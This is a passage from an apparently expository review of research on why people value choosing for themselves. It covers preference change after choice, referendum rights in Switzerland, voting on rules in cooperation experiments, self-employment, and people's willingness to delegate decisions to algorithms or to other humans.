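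Each participant did this with eight target lotteries. On average, the 298 people who had first chosen the targets picked them over the new lotteries 6.05 times out of 8, and the 288 who had first rejected them did so 6.02 times. Several of the final choices were too easy to be informative, since more than 85% of both groups took the target. In the four closest pairs, about 60% of the first group and 58% of the second took it, and the difference was still not significant.

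By contrast, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had all corrected for Chen and Risen's problem in some way. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero, and they found no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama's earlier critical review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013), put the average at 0.26, according to Alós-Ferrer and Granic.

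These results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of choice people make. Choosing between two holidays reveals something about a person's tastes and gives them something to regret, while taking a lottery because it pays 20 pence more does neither. Nakamura and Kawabata's other experiments also suggest that merely selecting something isn't enough, since people did not come to like a face more after picking it as the rounder of two, or as the one they liked less.

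How long the change lasts is also uncertain. Nakamura and Kawabata cite a study by Sharot and others that still found it after two and a half to three years. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used a different method to mislead people about which face they had chosen, found no difference in ratings after two weeks.

### The prospect of choosing, and learning from the results

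People may also value a choice before they make it. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado scanned people's brains while showing them a symbol for whether they would pick between two keys themselves or accept a computer's pick. They could expect the same amount of money either way. The symbol for choosing produced more activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards such as food and money.

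*The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* replicated the finding in a larger group of healthy people. The striatum's response was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression. The finding fits the idea that the prospect of choosing is itself rewarding. But the striatum also responds to things that are merely important or attention-grabbing, so a scan can't show that people enjoyed the prospect.

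In *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (2014), Jeffrey Cockburn and colleagues had people learn which options tended to give rewards, sometimes by choosing freely and sometimes by taking the option a computer selected. People later preferred options they had chosen freely to equally rewarding ones the computer had selected, but only when the options usually gave rewards.

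Cockburn and colleagues proposed that people learn more from a good result when they chose freely. Learning models usually describe a person's estimate of an option, V, as moving part of the way towards each new reward r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves after each result. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who uses α = 0.2 for every result will end up with an estimate near the true average, 0.5. Someone who uses 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a loss will end up around 0.75, which is 50% too high, because at that point a win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss lowers it by the same amount, 0.1 × 0.75.

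In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, Valérian Chambon and colleagues (2020) found in four experiments that people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices, but not after imposed ones. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who pick their own restaurants will tend to overrate them and may be slow to notice when a friend's suggestions are better.

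Alternatively, a reward may count for more when a person has chosen freely. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* found that a learning model could explain how often people preferred to choose only if it included a "free choice bonus", a fixed amount added to every reward from a free action. The distinction matters for welfare because uneven learning makes people misjudge how good an option is, whereas the bonus could reflect a real benefit of choosing.

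*A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) compared liking under free and imposed selection more directly. When people could choose between cues, their liking rose for the ones they selected more often, but when the experiment fixed the selection, their liking fell for the frequently selected cues. The rise may partly reflect Chen and Risen's problem, since people probably selected the cues they already liked, but that can't explain the fall.

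### Is it the choosing, or believing that one chose?

In the holiday experiment, participants in the blind-choice group had no influence over which destination they liked or got to consider. Both they and the people in the computer groups pressed a button. The important difference was that the blind-choice group believed they had chosen. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) likewise found that people came to like faces more when they had rejected them but wrongly believed they had chosen them.

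Dissonance could explain the effect, because people who think a computer chose have no decision of their own to justify. So could the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. Someone who believes an unconscious preference made them pick Thailand has a reason to think they like it, which a computer's random pick wouldn't give them. On this account, the effect comes from what the choice seems to reveal about the person's taste and has little to do with valuing control.

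Self-perception fits the result for faces that people picked as rounder, since those choices revealed nothing about liking. It fits less well with Nakamura and Kawabata's last experiment, in which people still showed the effect after learning that their choices had been random. They may have formed an opinion of the faces while they thought they had chosen them, and not revised it. Ordinary choices also make people think harder about the options, which could change their ratings without dissonance or self-perception.

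Whichever explanation is right, part of the value of choosing may arise only once a person has chosen, or thinks they have. This differs from caring about authorship, as some people in the puzzle experiment seemed to, because the chosen thing itself comes to seem better. Suppose a diner would get 6 points of enjoyment from a dish a friend ordered and 7 from the same dish if they ordered it themselves. An economist who defines the outcome as the dish would call the extra point intrinsic value, since the food is no better, while one who defines it as enjoyment would call the point instrumental. Either way, the diner loses the point by letting the friend order. The holiday experiment is only indirect evidence for such a gain, because it asked people how happy they expected to be and nobody went on holiday.

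Preference change probably explains little of what people pay to choose between equally good lotteries. They decide whether to pay before they pick, so preference change could raise their offers only if they expected to like a lottery more after picking it. It more plausibly explains the prices Langer's office workers named for their lottery tickets, because they had already picked the tickets.

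## Are people better off when they decide for themselves?

People may be willing to pay for a choice that does them no good, so other researchers have compared people who have a say in a decision with people who don't.

### Swiss citizens and their foreign neighbours

Swiss citizens can vote directly on the laws and spending of their canton, one of the country's 26 states. They can also force such a vote by collecting enough signatures, which is much easier in some cantons than in others. Foreign residents live under the same laws but have no vote. Frey and Stutzer used this difference between citizens and foreigners to separate the value of having a say from the value of the resulting policies.

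They scored each canton's referendum rights from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest). They then used a survey from 1992 to 1994 in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a 10-point scale. Citizens and foreigners should benefit equally if referendums only lead to better policies, but citizens should benefit more if people also value having a say.

| Average satisfaction with life | Weak referendum rights | Strong referendum rights | Difference |
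|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.176 | 8.402 | +0.226 |
| Foreign residents | 7.625 | 7.602 | −0.023 |

The foreigners' difference estimates the value of the policies alone, while the citizens' difference also includes the value of the vote. Subtracting the foreigners' difference from the citizens' gives 0.226 − (−0.023) = 0.249 points for the vote itself, an estimate that is significant only at the 10% level.

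Frey and Stutzer then controlled for age, health, income, the canton's language and other characteristics. Each extra point of referendum rights was associated with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with life, but only about 1 percentage point among foreigners. Frey and Stutzer concluded that about two-thirds of the citizens' benefit was procedural utility. This procedural part amounted to about 9 percentage points between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest. That estimate looks suspiciously large, because the gap between the highest and lowest income groups was only 6.5 percentage points.

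Only the right to vote seemed to matter. Citizens were no more satisfied relative to foreigners in cantons that had higher turnout in national ballots or held more ballots. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people value being able to take part even if they rarely do. That is plausible, but a canton's average turnout is weak evidence of whether the people who voted enjoyed it.

#### Did foreigners really get the same policies?

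The calculation assumes that cantonal policies are as good for foreigners as for citizens. But referendums bring policies closer to what voters want, and foreigners may want something else. In that case some of the citizens' extra satisfaction comes from the policies.

At least one kind of referendum hurt immigrants. Many Swiss municipalities used to let citizens vote on whether individual immigrants could become Swiss. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner (2019) found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once courts made municipalities hand these decisions to elected politicians.

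#### Is it the referendums or the language?

All seven cantons where most people speak French or Italian are among the nine that Frey and Stutzer classed as having weak rights. Comparing cantons with weak and strong rights therefore largely means comparing language regions.

Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, returned to the question with newer data and more careful controls for language and religion. They found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either after controlling for language or within the language groups.

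Frey and Stutzer had controlled for language too, but only for an effect on satisfaction that citizens and foreigners share. This doesn't help if the gap between the two groups also varies by language region. For example, a French-speaking foreigner in Geneva may settle more easily than a foreigner in Zurich who has to cope with Swiss German.

The new result is about the overall link between direct democracy and happiness, so it doesn't directly refute the comparison between citizens and foreigners. But more than 80% of residents were citizens. If direct democracy made citizens much happier, the overall link should have been visible, unless direct democracy made foreigners much less happy.

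Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also questioned the theory behind the original finding. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen later told Swissinfo that the effect on happiness disappears once the analysis includes people's satisfaction with democracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if referendums make people happier by making them more satisfied with their democracy, controlling for that satisfaction would hide a real benefit.

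The Swiss data are at best weak evidence that a right to vote makes people happier. A better test would be to choose at random who gets a say.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, ran such a test with 276 students at Brown University. They measured how the students behaved under a rule but not how happy they were with it.

The students played in groups of four, meeting one other member of the group in each round. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points. If both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. A selfish player would always defect, and by the tenth round only about 7% of students were still cooperating.

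Each group then voted on a fine that would reduce a lone defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player whose counterpart cooperates earns more by cooperating (50 points) than by defecting (48). But cooperating with a defector still earns only 10 points, so a player who cares only about points has to be about 94% sure that the other player will cooperate before doing the same. The fine therefore works only if players trust each other to respond to it.

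After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count it. If it didn't, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether they had a fine and whether their group or the computer had made the decision, then played ten more rounds. In the first of these, the cooperation rates with a fine were as follows:

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
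|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing, because groups that chose the fine contained more people who had voted for it, and those people were more cooperative anyway. Everyone voted, even in groups where the vote didn't count, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way. Among supporters of the fine, the difference in cooperation was 24 percentage points (p = 0.009). Among opponents there was no difference in that round, though those in groups that had chosen the fine cooperated more in some later rounds.

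The supporters voted and got the rule they wanted in both cases, so the only difference was whether the vote had decided the matter.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, developed a second correction, which doesn't require knowing how people would have voted under an imposed rule. They applied it to the Brown data, including some later sessions:

1. In groups that chose the fine, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated.
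2. Across all the groups whose votes counted, 53% of students had voted for the fine and 47% against.
3. If the groups that chose the fine had had that mix of voters, their cooperation rate would have been 0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 40%, or about 61%.
4. Under an imposed fine, 48% cooperated.

The effect of choosing is therefore about 13 percentage points (p = 0.04), compared with 22 before the correction.

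#### Why would a vote make people cooperate?

When a group votes for the fine, its members also learn that others support it, which might make those others seem more trustworthy. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman tested this with another 148 students. Some of them learned that at least two of the four people in their group had voted for the fine, although the computer had imposed it. Of the supporters who knew this, 62.5% cooperated, still well below 82%. The researchers concluded that this information could explain only about a fifth of the effect.

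But a vote can also build trust in a way this test doesn't rule out. People who have just chosen a rule together may feel that their group will stick to it, and expect the others to feel the same.

An experiment at the University of York, which Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei describe in the same paper, supports this explanation. Students spent 20 minutes adding up numbers for either a flat £8 or a piece rate of 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how to be paid, and a computer decided for the others. Each student's earnings depended only on their own work. Students whose groups had voted for the piece rate gave about 7 more correct answers than students whose groups had it imposed. Correcting for how each student had voted reduced the difference to 3.5 answers, on a base of 41, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.21). One experiment with 216 students can't rule out a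 modest effect, but having a say may have less effect when nobody has to rely on anyone else.

The extra cooperation at Brown was worth money, since two players who cooperated each earned 10 points more than two who defected. So choosing the rule had instrumental value, even though the rule was the same. The experiment doesn't show that anyone enjoyed choosing.

#### Later experiments

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, reviewed experiments on whether people cooperate more under rules they have voted for. Many found that they do, but a considerable number found no effect and a few found a negative one. In one of these experiments, by Carlo Gallier, voting for sanctions made supporters more cooperative but made the people they had outvoted less cooperative to an equal degree.

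The benefit may also depend on the size of the group. In an experiment by Thomas Jensen and Thomas Markussen, voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. In a small group, voters learn more from the vote about the people they are about to deal with, and each has a bigger share in the decision. Either could explain the result, so it doesn't settle why voting works.

Kamei (2016), in *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, found signs that people who had voted in one rule also cooperated more under another rule they hadn't chosen. But the benefit doesn't seem to pass to successors. In *Inherited Institutions*, people cooperated more under a rule they had voted in, but a second generation of players who inherited it did not.

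Culture may matter too. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found in Switzerland that mild fines worked much better when people voted for them. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with students and workers in China, who cooperated most when the rule was imposed. Vollan and colleagues think this reflects authoritarian norms. That may be right, but the review also mentions positive effects of elections and village votes in Uganda, Egypt and Indonesia, so the difference isn't simply between Western countries and the rest.

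### Having a say at work, or having no boss

Benz and Stutzer estimated that being consulted about pay had a large effect on how satisfied the British workers they studied were with their pay. Frequent consultation raised the probability of being one point more satisfied, on a five-point scale, by 8.4 percentage points. An increase in hourly pay from about £5.20 to £8.60 raised that probability by 5.5 percentage points.

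Much of the effect of consultation seems to come from working for a better employer. The effect fell by about a third when Benz and Stutzer controlled for how well managers and staff got on, and by roughly another third when they controlled for consultation on other subjects, such as safety. The rest was still clearly above zero, and it hardly changed when they also controlled for satisfaction with other parts of the job. This makes it less likely that consulted workers were just cheerful people.

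If anything, consultation mattered less to underpaid workers than to others, although Benz and Stutzer had expected it to matter more. A worker who has explained why they deserve a raise and still doesn't get one may feel worse than one who was never asked.

Only about 6% of the workers said that managers often consulted them about pay, and being consulted gives workers much less control than deciding. Self-employed people do decide for themselves. *Being Independent Is a Great Thing* (Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey, 2008) used surveys from Germany, Britain and Switzerland that followed the same people over several years. The self-employed were more satisfied with their work than employees were, even after allowing for income and hours. In a companion study of 23 countries, Benz and Frey attributed most of the difference to more interesting work and greater autonomy.

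Many people also seem to give up income for this independence. Barton Hamilton (2000) estimated that the median American man who had run a business for ten years earned 35% less than he would have as an employee. That looks like a very large control premium, though some of these men may have expected to earn more than they did.

People who can't stand having a boss are more likely to start a business, and those who dislike running one tend to give it up. The self-employed at any moment are therefore mostly people whom self-employment suits, so their satisfaction doesn't show how a contented employee would feel if they had to work for themselves.

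Following the same people over time removes differences in temperament, but people tend to change jobs when they are fed up, so almost any new job will look like an improvement. Dominik Hanglberger and Joachim Merz (2015) accounted for this using German data. They found that self-employment raised satisfaction in the first few years but found no lasting effect. Much of the apparent benefit of being one's own boss may therefore come from leaving a bad job.

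### When a mother chooses

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, asked whether choosing motivates everyone equally. They gave anagrams to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, some European American and others from Chinese or Japanese American families.

Each child worked on one of six categories of anagram, such as animals or food, with a marker in one of six colours. One group picked the category and the colour themselves. The experimenter picked for a second group, and a third group believed that their mothers had picked for them. The researchers gave the second and third groups the same materials the first group had chosen, so the tasks were equally attractive on average across the groups.

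The European American children solved far more anagrams when they had chosen for themselves than when anyone else had. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, next best when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when the experimenter had. When the children could later do as they liked, the time they spent on more anagrams followed a similar pattern.

In a second experiment, older children played a computer game that taught arithmetic. The game involved trivial choices, such as the name of a spaceship. European American children again did best when they made these choices themselves. Asian American children did best when they believed their classmates had made them, but not when the choices came from children at another school.

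The Asian American children did better when they chose for themselves than when a stranger chose for them. Unlike the other children, they also responded well when someone close to them chose. People often wrongly cite these results as evidence that Asian children don't care about choice.

Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam (2008) looked at this more directly with Chinese children in Hong Kong. Children who were close to their mother or teacher were about equally motivated whether they or the adult chose. Those who were not close to the adult were more motivated when they chose for themselves. This suggests that closeness to the adult explains at least part of the apparent cultural difference. It doesn't explain why European American children, who were presumably close to their mothers too, did badly when their mothers chose. They may have taken the choice as interference, while the Asian American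 children took it as support.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies and found that having a choice generally increased people's motivation, effort and performance. The benefit was larger for children than for adults, and larger when the choice had nothing to do with the task, like the colour of a marker. Such choices can't do much to improve the work, so the benefit must come mainly from having chosen.

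### When every option is bad

People who choose from bad options can end up less satisfied than people who are simply given one, even though people often like a thing more after picking it. Simona Botti and Sheena Iyengar (2004) found this in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*. They offered people either appealing or unappealing options, such as yogurts in pleasant or unpleasant flavours. Some people chose for themselves and others had to take what they were given.

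People who had chosen were more satisfied than those who hadn't when the options were appealing, but less satisfied when the options were unappealing. Yet people who only imagined the situation wanted to choose in both cases.

DeCaro and colleagues' card players, by contrast, still gained a little satisfaction from picking the deck even when the payoff was poor. But they did not know a deck was bad when they picked it, and they could easily put a poor card down to luck. Someone who compares four unpleasant yogurts and picks one has thought about what is wrong with each, and can blame only themselves for how it tastes.

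Botti and Ann McGill (2006) tested the role of responsibility by varying how much the options differed. When the options were clearly different, people who chose were happier with good results and unhappier with bad ones than people who hadn't chosen. When the options were hard to tell apart, choosing made much less difference. People can't take much credit or blame for a result if they had no real basis for their choice.

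### Taking an infant off life support

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied a much more serious case, using interviews with American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the American hospitals the parents had to make the decision, while in France the doctors made it unless the parents objected.

Both groups were grieving, but the American parents expressed more guilt and doubt about what they might have done differently. The French parents were more likely to believe nothing else could have happened. Even so, the American parents generally did not wish the doctors had decided for them.

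The interviews can't show that making the decision caused the extra guilt, because they covered few families, and France and the United States differ in their hospitals and in what people expect of doctors. A French parent who suddenly had to decide might have suffered more than an American one, and an American parent whose doctor decided without asking might have been furious.

The researchers therefore asked people to imagine being the parent of such a baby. Those who imagined making the decision themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, but they were still reluctant to give up the decision. Imagined grief is weak evidence about real grief, but here the participants differed only in who decided, and the result agreed with the interviews.

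As with Norma, a parent who hands the decision to a doctor may still feel guilty, because handing it over is also a decision. The French parents were spared this guilt because their doctors never put the question to them in that form.

### When does choosing make people worse off?

The best-supported answer is that choosing makes people worse off when the options are bad and they feel responsible for the result. The yogurt experiments randomly assigned who got to choose, so neither temperament nor culture can explain the reversal. Bad options alone may not be enough, because people have less reason to blame themselves if they can't tell the options apart or can attribute the result to luck.

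There is much less evidence that high stakes have this effect. The parents faced enormous stakes, but both of their options were terrible, and no study has separated the effect of high stakes from the effect of bad options. Choosing a career or a spouse also has high stakes, and few people would be happier if someone else chose for them. Higher stakes probably make a good choice more satisfying and a bad one more painful.

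Culture seems to matter mainly by shaping how people see whoever chooses for them. A mother's choice can feel like care or interference, and a rule imposed by an authority can seem legitimate or arbitrary. People within a culture also differ widely. In Freundt and colleagues' online experiment, more than a quarter of participants were willing to pay to avoid choosing between two acceptable lotteries.

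The people who imagined choosing between bad options still wanted the choice, and so did most of the bereaved American parents, so doctors can't count on people to say when they would rather not choose. A doctor who wants to spare parents some guilt could recommend a course of action and ask whether they object, which leaves them a veto without making them feel they alone decided.

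## Does it matter whether the other chooser is a person or a machine?

People may refuse to let an AI choose for them because they doubt it would choose well, because they dislike leaving the matter to a machine however good its choices are, or because they want to choose for themselves. People with the last reason would turn down a human helper too. A better system can address the doubt, and a human adviser can address the dislike of machines, but neither helps someone who wants to make the choice themselves.

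### How to tell the reasons apart

Suppose a manager earns a bonus that depends on how well her new recruits perform. She expects £100 if she picks them herself, but she could let a delegate do it, either a piece of software or a colleague. Let B be the bonus she expects with the delegate, d what choosing is worth to her in itself, and k how much she minds having that particular delegate. She keeps the choice whenever

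100 + d > B − k.

If she refuses software that would earn her £110, we can't tell why. She may think it would earn her only £90, she may dislike using software, or she may like choosing for herself. Showing her the software's record, if she believes it, sets B at 110 and rules out the first explanation. To learn about k, an experimenter also has to offer her a human delegate with the same record.

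Suppose she would accept the software if it earned her at least £112, and the colleague if he earned her at least £118. Then d + k is 12 for the software and 18 for the colleague. She needs £6 more to accept the colleague, so a preference for people over machines can't be why she refused the software. She might still dislike both delegates for different reasons and not care about choosing. But when many people keep a choice rather than give it to either kind of delegate, a wish to choose is a simpler explanation than two separate dislikes.

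A manager who overrates her own judgement may refuse both delegates even if d and k are zero, so the experimenter has to measure overconfidence separately.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than humans. In their experiments, seeing a statistical model make mistakes made people less willing to bet on its forecasts, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

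Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the decisions turned out well. They traced the objection to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. But Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person.

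Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the alternative to the algorithm. If the alternative is their own forecast, people who like making forecasts will look averse to algorithms. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants slightly adjust a model's forecasts. About 70% of them chose to use the model, compared with slightly under half of those who couldn't adjust its forecasts. Small adjustments do little to protect against a bad model, so this was an early hint that people wanted some control as well as accuracy.

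### Refusing the human as well

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, came close to making the comparison needed for the manager's case. They ran two laboratory experiments in which participants' decisions affected their pay. One was about hiring, which involves judging people, and the other was about forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the number and kind of decisions. Each participant decided separately how much to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent, so differences between groups of people can't explain the results.

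Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that these delegates performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf concluded that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for making one's own decisions. If so, efforts to win people's trust in AI will achieve little unless they also address people's desire to decide for themselves.

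This is good evidence that dislike of machines is not the main reason people refuse. It is weaker evidence that they refuse because they want to choose, since overconfidence could also explain it. A participant who learns that the AI does better on average may think that she is better than average. Overconfidence explained only a small part of the control premium in the London experiment with coloured shapes, but people probably have firmer opinions about how well they judge job applicants than about how well they judge shapes.

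Doubt about an algorithm's competence does explain some of the resistance to it. In the earlier *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measured how strongly each participant resisted ceding control to an algorithm by varying the payment for doing so. Information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it, but they still used it less than they should have.

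### What people may have against a human delegate

In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) also found that people would rather delegate to an AI than to a person, especially when the decision could lead to losses. They linked this to social risk, the risk of depending on somebody else. A colleague who picks the manager's recruits might be lazy, favour a friend or think less of her for asking. Many people also mind losing money more when a person has let them down than when they were unlucky. Few people would feel betrayed by software, even though it can fail just as badly.

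In one of their studies, showing people how the delegate reached its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI. That fits the explanation, because knowing how a colleague decides can ease suspicions about their motives, and people may not have had such suspicions about the AI.

The finding about losses agrees with Meemann's study, in which participants facing lotteries with losses offered less to stop a computer from choosing for them than to stop a person. The exceptions are the Japanese principals who valued decision rights more when the other chooser was a program than when it was a person.

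People seem fairly willing to let chance decide for them. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment paid about half as much to stop a coin from making their choice as to stop a person from making it. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025), in *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control*, found no preference for control when a lottery decided whether subjects' pay depended on their own answer or on a partner's. But the lottery picked their own answer half the time, so it took away only part of their control.

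### When someone else has to decide

People often can't make a decision themselves and can at most say who should make it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied such a case in an online experiment about redistributing money. Participants couldn't redistribute the money themselves, so a wish to make the decision could not affect the comparison between human and machine.

Over 60% of participants preferred the algorithm, and worries about a biased human did not explain the preference. Participants also rated the decisions that humans made more favourably than the algorithm's, so people can evidently prefer a machine beforehand and still be less content with what it decides.

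However, when surveys asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks, a strong majority in every country wanted a human to decide. Telling respondents about the human's expertise raised that share by only about 3 percentage points, so they seem to have already assumed the expertise or cared about something else.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The surveys asked about hypothetical decisions with serious risks, whereas the experiment involved modest amounts of real money. The same person may want a human surgeon to decide whether to operate and still be glad to have software divide a bonus. But the surveys are a reason not to conclude that dislike of machines has disappeared.

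### Handing over a moral decision

People may also feel differently about machines when they have to make a hard decision themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this in two online studies with 5,639 participants, who had to choose between two donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to provide a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International to provide vitamin A for seven children. Both options reduce the risk of death for children under five.

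Participants could also delegate the decision, in which case they would never learn the result. For some the delegate was an AI, and for others it was another participant. The researchers didn't explain how either delegate would decide. (They had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated human decisions.)

The first study used mostly students from Karlsruhe, and the second used broader samples from Germany and the United States. Some participants in the second study knew that their answer would not lead to a donation. For the other participants, and for everyone in the first study, the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

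| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to another person |
|---|---|---|
| Students, real donation | 17% | 7% |
| German and US samples, real donation | 30% | 16% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical donation | 26% | 21% |

People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to a person every time. Real consequences made them more willing to delegate to the AI but less willing to delegate to a person, which the researchers had not expected. In the second study, the AI led by about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and about 5 when it wasn't. We would expect a shift in this direction if the earlier surveys had missed people's real attitudes because nothing was at stake.

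#### Better judgement or less responsibility?

Hüholt and Szech think people delegated partly to avoid responsibility. Participants who delegated reported less responsibility than those who didn't, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. These ratings can't show whether delegating reduced people's sense of responsibility, because people who already feel little responsibility may be more willing to delegate.

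The students' own explanations suggest instead that more of them delegated to the AI mainly because they thought it would choose better. About 400 students were offered the AI as a delegate, and about 400 were offered a person. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said that it would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 1 expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. Delegating to avoid responsibility was therefore about as common in both groups.

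Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was partly an excuse. In the second study, all participants rated the AI's capability for such decisions from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it an average of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person gave the AI 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so the situation must have affected their opinion. People who could use a capable AI to escape a hard decision had a motive to think it capable.

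A less cynical explanation is that participants may have reasoned that researchers would not let an AI decide about real donations unless it was reasonably good at it. Either way, the increase is small.

Most people refused both delegates, including 83% of the students who could have used the AI, so the AI was popular only by comparison with another person. We can't call this a control premium, because keeping the decision cost them nothing and neither charity was the right answer. People who found the decision hard delegated much more often. In the second study, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy.

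### The people on the receiving end

Delegating can be convenient for the person who does it but unwelcome to someone else. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which lenders could make the lending decision themselves or delegate it, and borrowers then decided whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human.

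Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm. The researchers kept the financial incentives the same, so the borrowers were reacting to how the decision was made. They attributed the drop to how little effort or involvement the lender seemed to have put in. Borrowers often repay partly out of gratitude, which is hard to feel toward a lender who didn't make the decision.

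People who delegate seem to anticipate such reactions. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants let an AI make their decisions about 40% of the time, and more readily when the other player wouldn't know. Their earnings fell when the other player knew about the AI, but not when its use was hidden. Making the AI act more like its user didn't prevent the losses, so the other players apparently wanted the person to make the decisions themselves.

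### Keeping the final say

A compromise between choosing and delegating is to let the machine recommend and the person overrule it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people weigh such control against better results. They ran three experiments about investing and dating, with 841 participants in total.

In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of either a human expert or an algorithm. Each adviser would either invest the money automatically or leave the final decision to the participant, and each had an expected return of 3% or 21%. One participant might compare an expert who left them the final decision and had an expected return of 3% with an algorithm that invested automatically and had an expected return of 21%. Every combination was possible, so neither adviser had an advantage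 overall.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Given the sample size, the true average could plausibly lie between about 3.4 and 4.1, so people may have had a mild preference for the human but not a strong one. Across the three experiments, both control and benefits affected the choice, and their relative importance depended on the context.

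The experiments stand up well to the common criticism that researchers tell participants more about one adviser than about the other. But no money was at stake, and every option involved an adviser, so the experiments can't show how many people would have preferred to invest without one.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied control in a game where participants set prices repeatedly for competing firms. Some could hand the pricing to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each series of rounds. Others received the algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%, and participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm.

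The power to override lets people correct mistakes, so this result alone doesn't show that they value control for its own sake. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether overriding actually helps. Its 292 participants made predictions and could rely on either an algorithm or another participant who was equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust its recommendations. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate, partly because participants were less likely to step in when a recommendation was especially bad.

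In that experiment, control made people's results less accurate, yet they still found the algorithm more attractive when they had it. They may have enjoyed having the last word or overrated their ability to spot mistakes. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a company selling such a system, because a veto attracts customers either way. It matters a good deal to the customers, who get something they value in the first case but only lose accuracy in the second.

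### An algorithm that imitates its user

A delegate choosing in matters of taste has to pick what the person would want, whereas one making forecasts has to be accurate. People seem to worry that a machine won't account for their individual preferences. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that patients resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is particular about them. So an algorithm that learns a person's tastes ought to be more welcome than one that treats everybody alike.

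Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author found the opposite in an experiment with lotteries. One of their algorithms always chose the lottery with the highest expected value, or average payment. Another used each participant's earlier choices to predict what that participant would choose, while avoiding clearly bad options.

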